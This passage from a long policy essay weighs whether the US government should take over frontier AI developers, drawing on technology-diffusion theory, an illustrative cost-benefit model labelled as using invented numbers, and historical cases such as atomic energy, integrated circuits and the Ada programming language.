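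The cumulative logic probably matters more for frontier models today than it did when Ding and Dafoe wrote. They thought a military would struggle to keep a lead in uses that drew on openly published research, such as image recognition, but could more easily keep one in complex weapons. Since then, the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their best methods. Masoud cites estimates that the cost of training a leading model has been rising two- to threefold a year and could pass $1 billion by the late 2020s. High costs and secret know-how are the usual signs of a cumulative asset, and under these conditions a few models could matter a great deal.

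In a footnote to the same paper, Ding and Dafoe remark that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality if states have "already internalized all the externalities", since governments build the weapons themselves and take their full consequences into account. The formula thus measures how much more attention an asset needs from the state, rather than how much power it confers. A low score can result from a takeover, so it doesn't prove that the takeover was a mistake. The formula also doesn't rule out Aschenbrenner's conclusion. A laboratory that skimps on security because its competitors do is imposing an externality on its country, and its secrets score high if they are important and a rival nation wants them. The formula doesn't settle whether the state should own the laboratory or simply help to guard it.

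### The case against the nuclear analogy

Much of the argument for a state takeover of AI developers relies on comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and several writers reject that comparison. Michael Horowitz wrote in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI seems much closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a weapon. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues against copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts their materials to weapons.

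Horowitz and Lauren Kahn give a fuller argument in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They write that nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important use in world politics and supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses everywhere. Making a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which a few countries can control. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, which smugglers have reportedly taken to China in large numbers. Even a crude, old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance. They conclude that export controls can delay a rival but cannot deny it the technology.

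Their argument is about treaties and export rules, and it has mixed implications for a takeover. If no ingredient of AI is scarce enough to control, a state that seizes an AI developer cannot keep the advantage it gains. But they infer this partly from AI's generality, and a technology can be widely used even when only a few control its best version. Advanced chips, for example, go into products across the economy, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture. The comparison with electricity cannot settle whether anyone can keep the best models from rivals, which is an empirical question.

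AI may also not be a general-purpose technology in Ding's sense. Drezner complains in the roundtable that the theory gives little help in recognizing such a technology in advance. Ding accepts the need for humility and recalls that people once had similar hopes for nanotechnology. Part of his evidence for AI is that machine learning patents draw citations from inventors in a wider range of fields than biotechnology patents do.

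The writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed the analogy as it applies to state control in early 2026, days after Thompson's essay on Anthropic. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he gives two reasons for rejecting it. One is that AI is more like industrialization than like a bomb. The Industrial Revolution also produced terrible weapons, including chemical and eventually nuclear ones, but free societies responded by banning or regulating particular uses rather than letting the state requisition any factory it liked. Patel would do the same with AI by outlawing destructive acts such as cyberattacks, whether a person or a machine carries them out, and by passing laws against government abuse.

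His other reason is that several companies can supply frontier AI. A government that dislikes Anthropic's terms can sign a voluntary contract with one of half a dozen competitors, so it has little excuse for overriding Anthropic's property rights.

Competition is a good answer to a government that wants access to a model, but a weaker one to Thompson and Smith. They object to private companies holding military power at all, so six such companies might worry them more than one. Patel has to answer that objection with his comparison with industry and his belief that nobody is qualified to oversee superintelligence, the government no more than a company.

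Patel agrees that if only one organization could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and people had reason to fear that its "insurmountable lead" would let it take over the world, that organization should not be a private company. He says his main disagreement with those who want the state in charge is that he expects many competitive companies at every stage of the supply chain, and they do not. His opposition to a state takeover therefore rests on a forecast, which evidence about how quickly competitors catch up could overturn. He predicted that within 12 months of a frontier model's appearance, almost anyone would be able to train one as good. If the delay grew to several years, or if one company pulled away from all the others, he would have to change sides.

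His condition is hard to meet, however. A six-month lead over competitors is hardly insurmountable.

### Whether AI will spread like electricity

Ding's prediction of a long delay is the part of his theory that events could most easily disprove. Jordan Schneider challenged it in their 2023 interview, arguing that electricity had to wait for national markets and ways of financing new businesses, but that both now exist, along with investors who already expect enormous gains. Ding answered the same point in December 2024 by saying that companies would still have to reorganize and people would still have to deploy and monitor the systems. He expected the process to take decades.

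Faster adoption would not by itself damage his argument. The country that uses a technology best still gains the most if it transforms the economy in 10 years instead of 50, though each month of interruption from a takeover would do more harm. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats the race as a contest for net benefits, meaning a country's gains minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so an interruption would count against the state that caused it.

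Wei and Solingen raise a harder problem by asking whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers, so that copies of the system become the main driver of its spread. In Ding's history, the scarce resource is engineers who can adapt a new technology to a bakery or a shipyard. If a model could do that job, a country would need access to a capable model and enough chips to run many copies of it, instead of a generation spent training engineers.

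Ding has acknowledged that using AI may require creativity or clear communication more than engineering, but this would be a bigger change. Advantage would move from schools and firms back towards models and compute, which a state can restrict, as the American government did when it stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners in June 2026. But firms would still need managers willing to change how they work, and hospitals would still have rules to follow. Those obstacles could keep a country behind even if it had as many copies of the model as it wanted.

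### When a short lead could last

A different objection is that the first country to automate research might stay ahead for good. Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting first-mover advantage and make AI's value more like that of a bomb, which a country either has or lacks. In June 2025 they set the possibility aside as ambiguous and unproven. That reply is somewhat weaker now that, as Croxton reported, experts think superintelligence may be close.

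Faster progress makes a lead of a few months worth more, as in Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War, but it does not by itself make the lead longer. A follower six months behind on the same path will still reach the same point six months later, and when progress slows again, the gap in capability narrows. The lead becomes permanent only if something else happens. The leader might accelerate in a way the follower cannot, for example because it has far more chips, or it might use the six months to sabotage the follower's work.

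Ding's answer to the idea of self-improving AI is about commerce, where factories and offices take time to change, and it is weaker when applied to cyberwarfare. An intelligence agency could use a superior hacking model within days, without retraining a workforce or redesigning buildings. If such an attack can produce a lasting advantage, the diffusion theory could be correct about the economy but irrelevant to who wins the contest. Otherwise, the follower catches up, and the contest again depends on who makes better use of AI.

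Some strategists therefore do not choose between leading at the frontier and widespread use. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue that the right balance depends on how hard it is to catch up. Where it is hard, they write, widespread use still matters, but a country should put more effort into defending the inputs and know-how behind its lead. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races between the United States and China, including those to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations, to bring it into the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries adopt. A government takeover might help with the first two. It seems unlikely to help with the others, since foreign customers have little reason to build their businesses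 on a model that belongs to the American government.

### State control without ownership

Widespread use reduces the value of seizing a developer, but it does not keep AI out of the state's hands, and Patel thinks it may make AI easier for the state to obtain. While three companies have the best models, a government that wants mass surveillance can pressure them, but they can refuse. Once openly available models are good enough to describe what a camera sees, the government no longer needs those companies' cooperation. He estimates that using an open model to process one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold every year, which would reduce the annual cost to $300 million two years later.

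The government also has ways to control companies it does not own. It issues permits for the power plants that data centres need, enforces antitrust law, and buys from the cloud and chip companies that AI developers depend on. Patel worries that officials could give those companies contracts on the unspoken condition that they stop dealing with a disobedient developer.

A state might also direct the spread of AI. Ding doubts that central direction works well. The Soviet Union was strong in research and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy could not adopt computers at scale, and the CIA identified this weakness in diffusion in a 1969 report. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) agrees with Ding that deployment matters more than the frontier, but argues that China may already be years ahead in deployment because its top-down industrial policy has put AI into factories,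 ports, power grids and hospitals. In his 2024 book, Ding judged the United States better placed to develop the skills that AI requires.

Soviet planners controlled an entire economy, so their failure is weak evidence of what would happen if a government owned one AI company and left its customers free. The historian Victor Seow points out in the roundtable that governments in Ding's own cases actively built schools and supply chains. A state-owned developer could in principle sell its model to every business in the country, much as a public utility sells electricity. Under the diffusion theory, a state has a reason to avoid ownership only if ownership makes the service worse, more secretive or less dependable for its users.

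## A worked comparison of takeover and private ownership

People who argue about state control usually treat AI either as a secret weapon, like the bomb, or as a widely used technology, like electricity. That contrast merges two questions. One is whether the holder of a technology can keep outsiders from using it. The other is whether its value comes from a few users, such as armed forces and intelligence agencies, or from many, such as ordinary firms. Any answer to the first can go with any answer to the second, so there are four cases:

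| | Value comes from few users | Value comes from many users |
|---|---|---|
| Holder can keep outsiders out | Bomb material and designs | Closed models sold as a service |
| Holder cannot keep outsiders out | Published methods that only a few militaries can integrate | Open-weight models |

A state that seizes bomb material can deny it to others and has few civilian customers to lose. Taking over the developer of an open-weight model, however, gives the state model weights it could already download. Published methods are also free to everyone, but an air force needs the right sensors, crews and command systems to use an image-recognition method. Its advantage then comes from its own organization, and taking over the company that published the method would add nothing.

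The leading American developers sell closed models, which are the difficult case. The export order of June 2026 showed that whoever holds these models can cut off users everywhere, and it showed how many users depended on them. People who make the security argument emphasize the holder's control, while those who make the diffusion argument emphasize the users' dependence.

A model can also be in different cells for different uses. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded in six or seven. The open model might be good enough for a firm that wants help with its accounts, but it would not be good enough for an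 intelligence agency.

### A simple model

For closed models, the answer depends on amounts. The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

- M is the yearly value of a military lead.
- L is the lead in years without a takeover, and L′ is the lead with one.
- E is the yearly value that firms get from using AI.
- d is the share of E that the country loses through the takeover.
- T is the number of years counted.

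A takeover pays when

M(L′ − L) > dET

The left side is the value of the extra lead, and the right side is the value of the lost use. The price of the shares does not appear, because compensation mostly moves money from taxpayers to investors without making the country poorer.

Suppose that M is $600 billion, E is $1,000 billion and T is three years, and that a takeover lengthens the lead from half a year to a year and a half. The gain is 600 × (1.5 − 0.5) = $600 billion. If the takeover reduces the value firms get from AI by a quarter, the loss is 0.25 × 1,000 × 3 = $750 billion, and the country is worse off. If it reduces that value by a tenth, the loss is $300 billion and the country is better off. The gain and loss are equal when the reduction, d, is 600 ÷ 3,000 = 0.2.

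Suppose the takeover lengthens the lead from six months to only eight. The extra two months are a sixth of a year, so the gain falls to $100 billion, and the takeover pays only if firms lose less than about 3 per cent.

The length of the original lead makes no difference by itself. A country with a five-year lead gains nothing if the lead is still five years after a takeover, while extending a lead from one month to 13 months gains as much as in the first example. Researchers can find L by measuring how long leads last, but nobody can observe L′ before a takeover.

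The value of widespread use does not determine whether a takeover benefits the state either. In the example, E is larger than M, as Ding's theory would predict, yet the state gains from a takeover at d = 0.1. A state that kept serving firms well could seize a widely used technology with little loss. It might even increase the technology's use if a private company with few competitors had been charging high prices and the state sold the service at cost.

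However, the damage could outlast the lead. If investors stayed away for ten years instead of three, a 10 per cent loss would cost $1,000 billion, and the break-even point would fall from 20 per cent to 6 per cent.

### If the lead could be decisive

A fixed value for each year of lead leaves out Aschenbrenner's main claim, that a lead in superintelligence could settle a conflict for good. To include it, suppose that a decisive victory is worth $20,000 billion, roughly two-thirds of a year's American output, and that a takeover raises its probability by 5 percentage points. That adds 0.05 × $20,000 billion = $1,000 billion to the gain.

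| Case | Gain ($bn) | Loss ($bn) | Net ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead grows from 6 to 18 months, d = 0.25 | 600 | 750 | −150 |
| Lead grows from 6 to 18 months, d = 0.1 | 600 | 300 | +300 |
| Lead grows from 6 to 8 months, d = 0.1 | 100 | 300 | −200 |
| Lead grows from 6 to 8 months, with the decisive prize, d = 0.25 | 1,100 | 750 | +350 |

Someone who believes in the prize can therefore accept a lot of economic damage for two extra months. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 5 percentage points, which nobody knows how to estimate. At 1 point, the prize adds only $200 billion, and the takeover just breaks even at d = 0.1.

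A takeover could also have a cost. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the assumptions that make a race for superintelligence attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If a lead really is decisive, a rival cannot let the leader finish without risking its own survival. They expect a race to raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI and of damage to liberal democracy. In the model, if a takeover made a war costing $100,000 billion 1 percentage point more likely, the expected cost would be $1,000 billion, which cancels the prize.

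Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it is confident that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their argument applies to any race, including one between private companies, so it counts against a takeover in particular only if China would find a government project more threatening than several competing firms. That seems likely, since a government that seizes its AI industry for national advantage makes that aim public.

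### How much longer the lead could become

A state can lengthen its lead by working faster or by making its work harder for rivals to copy. The most detailed estimate of the gain in speed comes from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagined a government project that gathers the country's AI chips and spends the same share of national output as the Apollo programme did at its peak, 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion a year. They calculated that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about two years ahead of the existing trend. The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, which they thought the government could arrange.

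Pooling the chips under one organization would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before, bringing the growth of training compute forward by about a year. This matches the one-year extension in the first example above, but there are several reasons to expect less than a year.

Private companies are already spending more than the Apollo program did. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will invest more than $720 billion in 2026, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). That is almost three times the yearly budget Berg and Ho imagined, so public money would add less than it would have in 2025. Most of the gain would have to come from pooling resources.

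Pooling would require the government to take over much more than the developers, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. To gain the full year, the government would have to commandeer chips that cloud companies now use to serve other customers, which would raise d as well as L′.

Berg and Ho measured compute, which is not the same as a lead. They acknowledge that developers need time for test runs before a very large training run, however many chips they have. Two teams with the same chips can also progress at very different speeds, because progress depends heavily on small decisions about whom to hire, which data to collect and how to fix a training run that goes wrong.

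China would also respond. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on centralizing the development of human-level AI, warns that China might centralize its own work, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the United States sped up by 12 months and China by 10, the American lead would grow by only two months, as in the unfavourable case above. The lead could grow by a year, but only if the government ran the project well and China did little in response.

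### Whether the damage could be small

A small d requires that investors keep investing, researchers keep working, new models keep reaching customers and allies keep buying.

A takeover would threaten investment most. Chang reports that the four companies' spending has nearly tripled in two years, and that investors are watching closely for returns. If the government seized a developer, the owners of other AI companies would wonder whether they were next. Fair compensation would help, but shareholders have paid for the chance of very large profits, and a government would be unlikely to pay for profits not yet made.

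Political interference could reduce the value of what remained. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the recent example of U.S. Steel, where the Trump administration used its special share to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The institute expects officials with power over AI companies to choose which technical approaches survive and to favour firms with political connections. It argues from other industries and does not estimate how much firms would lose. Its argument is most convincing for a permanent takeover, because officials would have years to interfere.

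The effect on talent depends on how many developers the government takes over. If it took over one, unhappy researchers and customers could move to another American company. The country would lose little, but the government would be left with a company in decline. If it took them all over, there would be no other American developer to move to, and the country would lose more. A serious attempt at a lasting military lead would probably require taking them all over. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* expects a successful national project to absorb friendly developers and block unauthorized ones.

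A takeover would slow releases because competition forces companies to sell better models sooner, to more people and for less money. Forethought points out that a single project would lack this incentive, and suggests a design that might restore it. The project would do only safety testing and pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. It would have to share access to models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them.

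This is the most concrete proposal for a takeover with a small d. Firms would still have a choice of suppliers, and the project could not charge them monopoly prices. But firms would receive models somewhat behind the best, and a project created to protect secrets would be under constant pressure to widen the gap. Forethought itself observes that a government could reverse these safeguards because they would be matters of policy, whereas a company that stops serving its customers goes out of business.

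The June 2026 order temporarily cut off allied firms and government users without warning and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, left them no contractual remedy. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again. Reiners (2026) wrote in October, in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, that the interruption was increasing Europe's desire for its own AI. Bosticco (2026) argues in *Why the United States Needs Europe in Order to Win the Technology Race* that Europe is both a vast market for American technology and a partner in producing it, so exploiting its dependence would weaken the United States against China.

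All of this happened while Anthropic was a private company, so d should include only the additional distrust that state ownership would cause. That might be modest if allies already assume that Washington can cut off their access. Allies also have few good alternatives in the short run. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and they consider training models at the leaders' pace out of reach for most states. Over time, allies can turn to open-weight models, so the loss would probably grow.

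It therefore seems possible to keep d below 0.1 for a few years if the government guards the weights and leaves hiring, pricing and sales to the companies. But a government that intends to leave those decisions to the companies has less reason to own them.

### Cheaper ways to get the same thing

The inequality compares a takeover with doing nothing, which is rarely the alternative. Suppose strict security rules, with government help, would lengthen the lead from six to 15 months and cost firms 2 per cent of the value they get from AI. With the same invented figures, the gain is $450 billion and the loss $60 billion, for a net gain of $390 billion. A takeover that lengthens the lead to 18 months at d = 0.1 nets only $300 billion. It is better than doing nothing but worse than the rules, because its three extra months are worth $150 billion but cost another $240 billion.

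One name for such alternatives is "soft nationalization", meaning a gradual increase in government control over private AI developers through many separate measures, without full ownership. Some would protect secrets, such as security clearances for important researchers, compulsory defences against hackers, and permanent government liaisons modelled on the inspectors whom the US nuclear regulator stations at power plants. Others would give the government a say in what companies do, through approval of large training runs, restrictions on customers, seats on the board or a "golden share" that carries a veto.

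The case for expecting soft nationalization instead of a Manhattan Project has three parts. American officials tend to believe that the country's lead came from competition, so they would hesitate to abolish it. Outright nationalization would be very hard because some laboratories are tightly integrated into companies worth more than a trillion dollars. And the government can probably meet its security needs with a combination of lesser measures, so it would seize the companies only as a last resort.

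The second part is the weakest. Google's market value would not stop a government convinced that superintelligence would decide the country's fate. The third part is stronger because it does not depend on how frightened officials are. The government may want control over cyberweapons, exports and security without wanting to run a service that helps people write letters. Even badly frightened officials would have reason to try the quicker measures first, and many would learn about the danger over several years rather than all at once.

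The term covers too much, however. It includes contracts and reporting rules like those in many ordinary industries, but also majority control of a board and central allocation of all large computing clusters, which give the state operational command and so amount to a takeover. Using the Defense Production Act to monopolize compute, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes, could have much the same result. The word "soft" describes how a government acquires control better than how much control the government ends up with.

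Some measures are softer still. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay from 2025, imagines officials visiting each laboratory and politely asking to follow its progress, backed by implied legal threats. Such monitoring could begin at once and tighten as the technology advanced. The essay's author disclaims legal expertise and relied partly on chatbots for the statutes, so the confident claim that existing laws would suffice deserves caution. Procurement is better established. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points to new federal purchasing standards that require the government to receive irrevocable rights to use the AI it buys. These rights secure the state's own access but don't prevent rivals from gaining access too.

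Measures short of takeover also have drawbacks. The R Street Institute cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set the routes and fares of privately owned American airlines. Alfred Kahn, the economist whom President Carter appointed to reform it, concluded that the industry had captured the board so thoroughly that only abolishing it would help. An elaborate permit system for AI companies could do similar damage without a change of ownership. The 2 per cent in the example above is plausible for security rules but probably too low for a rule requiring approval of every large training run.

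The inequality omits the value of waiting. Suppose that a takeover is equally likely to lengthen the lead by 12 months or by two, and that it costs firms $300 billion either way. A government that acts now can expect a gain of $350 billion, or a net benefit of $50 billion. If it first finds out which case it is in and acts only in the good one, it has an even chance of a $300 billion net benefit, which is worth $150 billion on average. The government should therefore wait unless the delay costs it more than $100 billion.

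Waiting works only while a takeover remains possible and useful. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models. Because the point of no return may go unnoticed, he recommends taking relatively cheap steps now to preserve the ability to intervene later. He is concerned with catastrophe rather than national advantage, but the same reasoning applies to both, because a state cannot capture a lead after the model has spread.

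### One project or several

Taking over the laboratories and merging them into one are separate steps, though many proposals for a takeover assume the government would do both. A government could own several laboratories and let them compete, and private companies could merge without a takeover. Most of the published debate, including Forethought's note, is about the merger.

A single project would remove the pressure on American companies to neglect safety in order to beat one another. But competition can also encourage safety, because companies examine one another's models and customers prefer reliable ones. A single project would have fewer separate systems for spies to attack, and it could draw on the government's best security. It would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew very large it would have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects. Its larger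 lead might give it time to pause at the most dangerous stage, but a government that had created it to beat China might find pausing politically hard.

Forethought considers the overall effect very unclear but tentatively judges that a single project would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and a small group could more easily keep the best systems for itself and use them to seize control of the state. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the same danger, also says that having several projects would relieve much of the concern. This is a serious problem for the chain-of-command argument for government control, which is meant to prevent a private coup.

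The disagreement about security is over whether the government could protect several laboratories as well as one. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, but its writers say that they are not security experts. If the government could do this, a merger would add little to L′ beyond pooled compute; otherwise, the case for a single project is much stronger, at least for models whose theft would be disastrous.

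Other proposals would share control among allies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* discusses the possibility that the first project to build human-level AI becomes, in effect, a world government. It argues that this possibility strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies to lead the project, under temporary rules and with reassurances for the countries left out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and open to its allies. It predicts that the partnership would be more secure than a company but less secure than a national project. In the model's terms, the United States would give up part of the longer lead to keep its allies as customers.

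## Historical evidence: atomic energy, chips, military software and encryption

The closest available evidence on how a government might take over an AI developer comes from older technologies that officials expected to shift the balance of power. Five such technologies are atomic energy, integrated circuits, the Pentagon's software, public-key encryption and stealth aircraft. For each, historians know roughly what the American or British state controlled, how long rivals stayed behind and who got to use the technology.

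Five cases cannot establish a rule. People cite them because they know how each one ended, and hindsight makes it easy to think that a technology was bound to spread or to stay secret. The sample also leaves out any secret that a government has kept perfectly, so it probably makes secrecy look less effective than it is.

Governments also take over industries because of war or ideology, for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The US government ran the country's railways from December 1917 to 1920, and its telephone lines for about a year, to manage the war effort and its aftermath. In 1947 and 1948 Britain's Labour government nationalized coal, railways and electricity, largely because it believed in public ownership. Nobody could have kept railways, telephones, coal or electricity from foreign rivals, and electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. A count of takeovers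 would therefore be weak evidence about excludability. The histories are more useful for checking single steps in the argument, such as whether rivals stayed out and whether state ownership was the reason.

### Atomic energy

During the Second World War the US Army's Manhattan Engineer District designed the atomic bomb and built the plants that made its explosive material. Congress decided who would control them afterwards in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission with five members. The law gave the state control of four things:

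- Fissile material: the Commission became the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and had to compensate anyone who had owned some.
- Production plants: only the Commission could own a facility capable of making enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Others could keep smaller facilities for research.
- Patents: Congress revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissile material or atomic weapons, with compensation, and allowed no new ones. Inventors had to report such discoveries to the Commission.
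- Information: "restricted data" meant all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. A scientist's own idea could be secret from the moment of conception, which lawyers call "born secret". Anyone who passed such data on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

Congress regulated uranium ore less strictly. Owners needed a licence to sell or export it once it had been mined, but in most cases it remained theirs. Ore would have been hard to keep from other countries anyway because, as Ding and Dafoe note, it turned out to be plentiful and widespread. Turning it into bomb material required enormous plants that very few countries could build, and the state owned those plants.

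The state could take all this easily because it already had most of it. The law required the president to transfer to the Commission the weapons, plants, contracts and technical information held by the Manhattan District and other agencies. The main fight in Congress was over whether soldiers or civilians would run the programme. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* says that an early bill, which promised more civilian control, stalled in the Senate because some of its provisions seemed to allow continued military influence. Companies operated plants as contractors in government facilities, under frequent inspection. Because nobody sold atomic power yet, 1946 is a weak precedent for seizing a company with paying customers.

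Secrecy failed against the most important rival, the Soviet Union, which spied on the project during the war in an operation code-named Enormoz. Pruitt (2021) names eight of the people who passed on secrets that enabled the first Soviet test in 1949. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team that worked on the bomb, handed over detailed designs of the implosion bomb, according to *Atomic Espionage*, an online history. Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, approached Soviet officials in New York during a vacation and offered his help. The project's security officers thought they had prevented such leaks. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes an internal history from 1944 whose writers believed that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out.

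The spying took place within a state project on guarded sites, with wartime powers over its staff, so it counts against the assumption that a government can keep secrets that companies cannot. The guards had a partial excuse, because the Soviet Union was an ally at the time and several of the spies acted from conviction rather than for money, which made them harder to spot.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from July 1945 to August 1949. Two months before it ended, the CIA thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying. On that estimate, spying shortened the monopoly by two or three years, from six or seven. It could not have saved more time because the Soviet government still had to find uranium, build reactors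 and extract plutonium, and a shortage of uranium slowed it down. In Romer's terms, it had stolen the design, A, but still needed the rival inputs, X.

Control of fissile material has kept other countries from building nuclear weapons for much longer than control of the design has. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Treaties, alliances and a lack of interest explain part of that, but the difficulty of making the material explains a good deal.

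Exclusion also lost the United States some goodwill. The 1946 law barred the country from sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In practice, the law ended most cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

Two years later the U.S. Congress replaced the law with one that separated civilian from military uses. Private companies could now own and run reactors under licence, hold patents on civilian inventions and apply for access to some of the secret data. The government could also cooperate with friendly countries on civilian uses. The state kept control of weapons and the system of restricted data. It also continued to own nuclear fuel, which companies had to lease until a 1964 law changed that. If Congress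 declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could take back the fuel and order plants to operate.

Atomic energy thus ended up under two kinds of ownership. This fits the claim that states keep technology that is military and excludable and release technology that depends on wide use, since only the government can lawfully buy a bomb but a power station can serve thousands of customers. Politics could also explain the split. Republicans who favoured private enterprise controlled the White House and Congress in 1954, and the Soviet Union had just started up a small nuclear power station, which made American officials worry about falling behind.

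Companies hesitated to invest under the new law until Congress limited their liability for accidents in 1957, and large commercial orders came only in the 1960s. The eight years of state monopoly probably did little economic harm, because the technology wasn't ready.

### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit, or chip, puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments in 1958. Kreps (2026) recounts in *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* that the Army was paying for him to stack ceramic wafers into modules, which he considered a dead end because any of the soldered joints could fail. He worked on an alternative while his colleagues were on vacation. The Air Force then sponsored two equivalent computers, one made from 9,000 separate components and the other from 587 integrated circuits. The comparison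 convinced the Air Force to pay Texas Instruments to produce chips at scale.

Early chips had most of the features that might tempt a state to take over their makers. Only a few companies could make them, missiles needed them, and the Defense Department and NASA were almost the only customers in the first four years of production, according to American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis*. The Air Force paid for most of Texas Instruments' first advanced chip factory, but the US government left the companies in private hands.

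Robert Noyce, who had invented a version of the chip that was easier to manufacture, wanted other customers. At Fairchild Semiconductor he accepted few military research contracts because he did not want officers directing his engineers. In 1964 Fairchild began selling simple chips to civilian buyers for less than they cost to make, hoping that large orders would bring the cost down. The economist John Tilton collected figures for the American industry in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). The last column is the government's share multiplied by total production.

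| Year | Production ($ million) | Average price per chip | Government's share | Government purchases ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | $50.00 | 100% | 4 |
| 1965 | 79 | $8.33 | 72% | 57 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 115 |

The government's share fell by almost two-thirds in six years, but its spending grew nearly thirtyfold. At average prices, its purchases rose from about 80,000 chips a year to about 50 million. A state factory that supplied only the armed forces would have had no civilian orders to spread its costs over.

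American Affairs traces a series of later advances to defence and intelligence money, not to the civilian market alone. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, paid for early work on the type of chip that transformed the industry in the 1970s, and it gave Fairchild substantial funds for low-power chips. The CIA, the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, sponsored optical technology for spy satellites. The contractor Perkin-Elmer used this technology in a machine, introduced in 1973, that made printing circuits much more productive. By 1982 DARPA was spending almost $100 million a year on a chip design programme, and the resulting software tools helped later companies design chips without owning a factory.

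From 1977 the Pentagon built a strategy on this arrangement. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, and William Perry, his undersecretary, expected electronics developed mainly for commercial products to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers of soldiers and weapons. The results included cruise missiles, precision weapons and stealth aircraft. Military advantage came from using widely sold technology well, and rarely required the newest version. Even now, 66 per cent of the Pentagon's chip spending goes on chips between 90 and 350 nanometres, made with processes introduced between about 1995 and 2004. American Affairs expects AI and autonomous drones to change that.

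But the technology spread abroad. Japan's Nikon reverse-engineered an American firm's machines for printing circuits, and by the early 1980s Japanese producers led in making memory chips. Today a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced chips, and the Pentagon accounts for less than 1 per cent of the market. In 2025 the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel to preserve domestic manufacturing. Kreps regards the government's loss of influence as a recurring pattern in American innovation. She thinks AI takes it further, because the government is a customer of frontier developers and was never their main sponsor.

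Public ownership might have kept more factories in the country, but it might also have produced an industry like the Soviet one, which was entirely state-owned and spent decades copying American chip designs without catching up.

### The Pentagon's programming language

While chips moved towards the civilian market, the Pentagon tried to develop its own approach to software. Ding and Dafoe cite this as an example of a government missing the value of a shared technology. By the mid-1980s, American weapons systems used about 400 programming languages and variants. Programmers could not easily move between systems or reuse one another's work, and software problems delayed weapons, raised their cost and sometimes led the Pentagon to cancel them. The Pentagon's remedy was Ada, a standard language for all the armed services.

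The problem was real, but the remedy separated military programmers from a civilian industry that was advancing much faster. One Pentagon executive admitted that adopting almost any existing language would have lowered costs and improved quality more than creating a new one. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found that defence and commercial software had become separate businesses that often did not share technology. Some technically skilled officers ignored the standard and wrote in C++, a commercial language.

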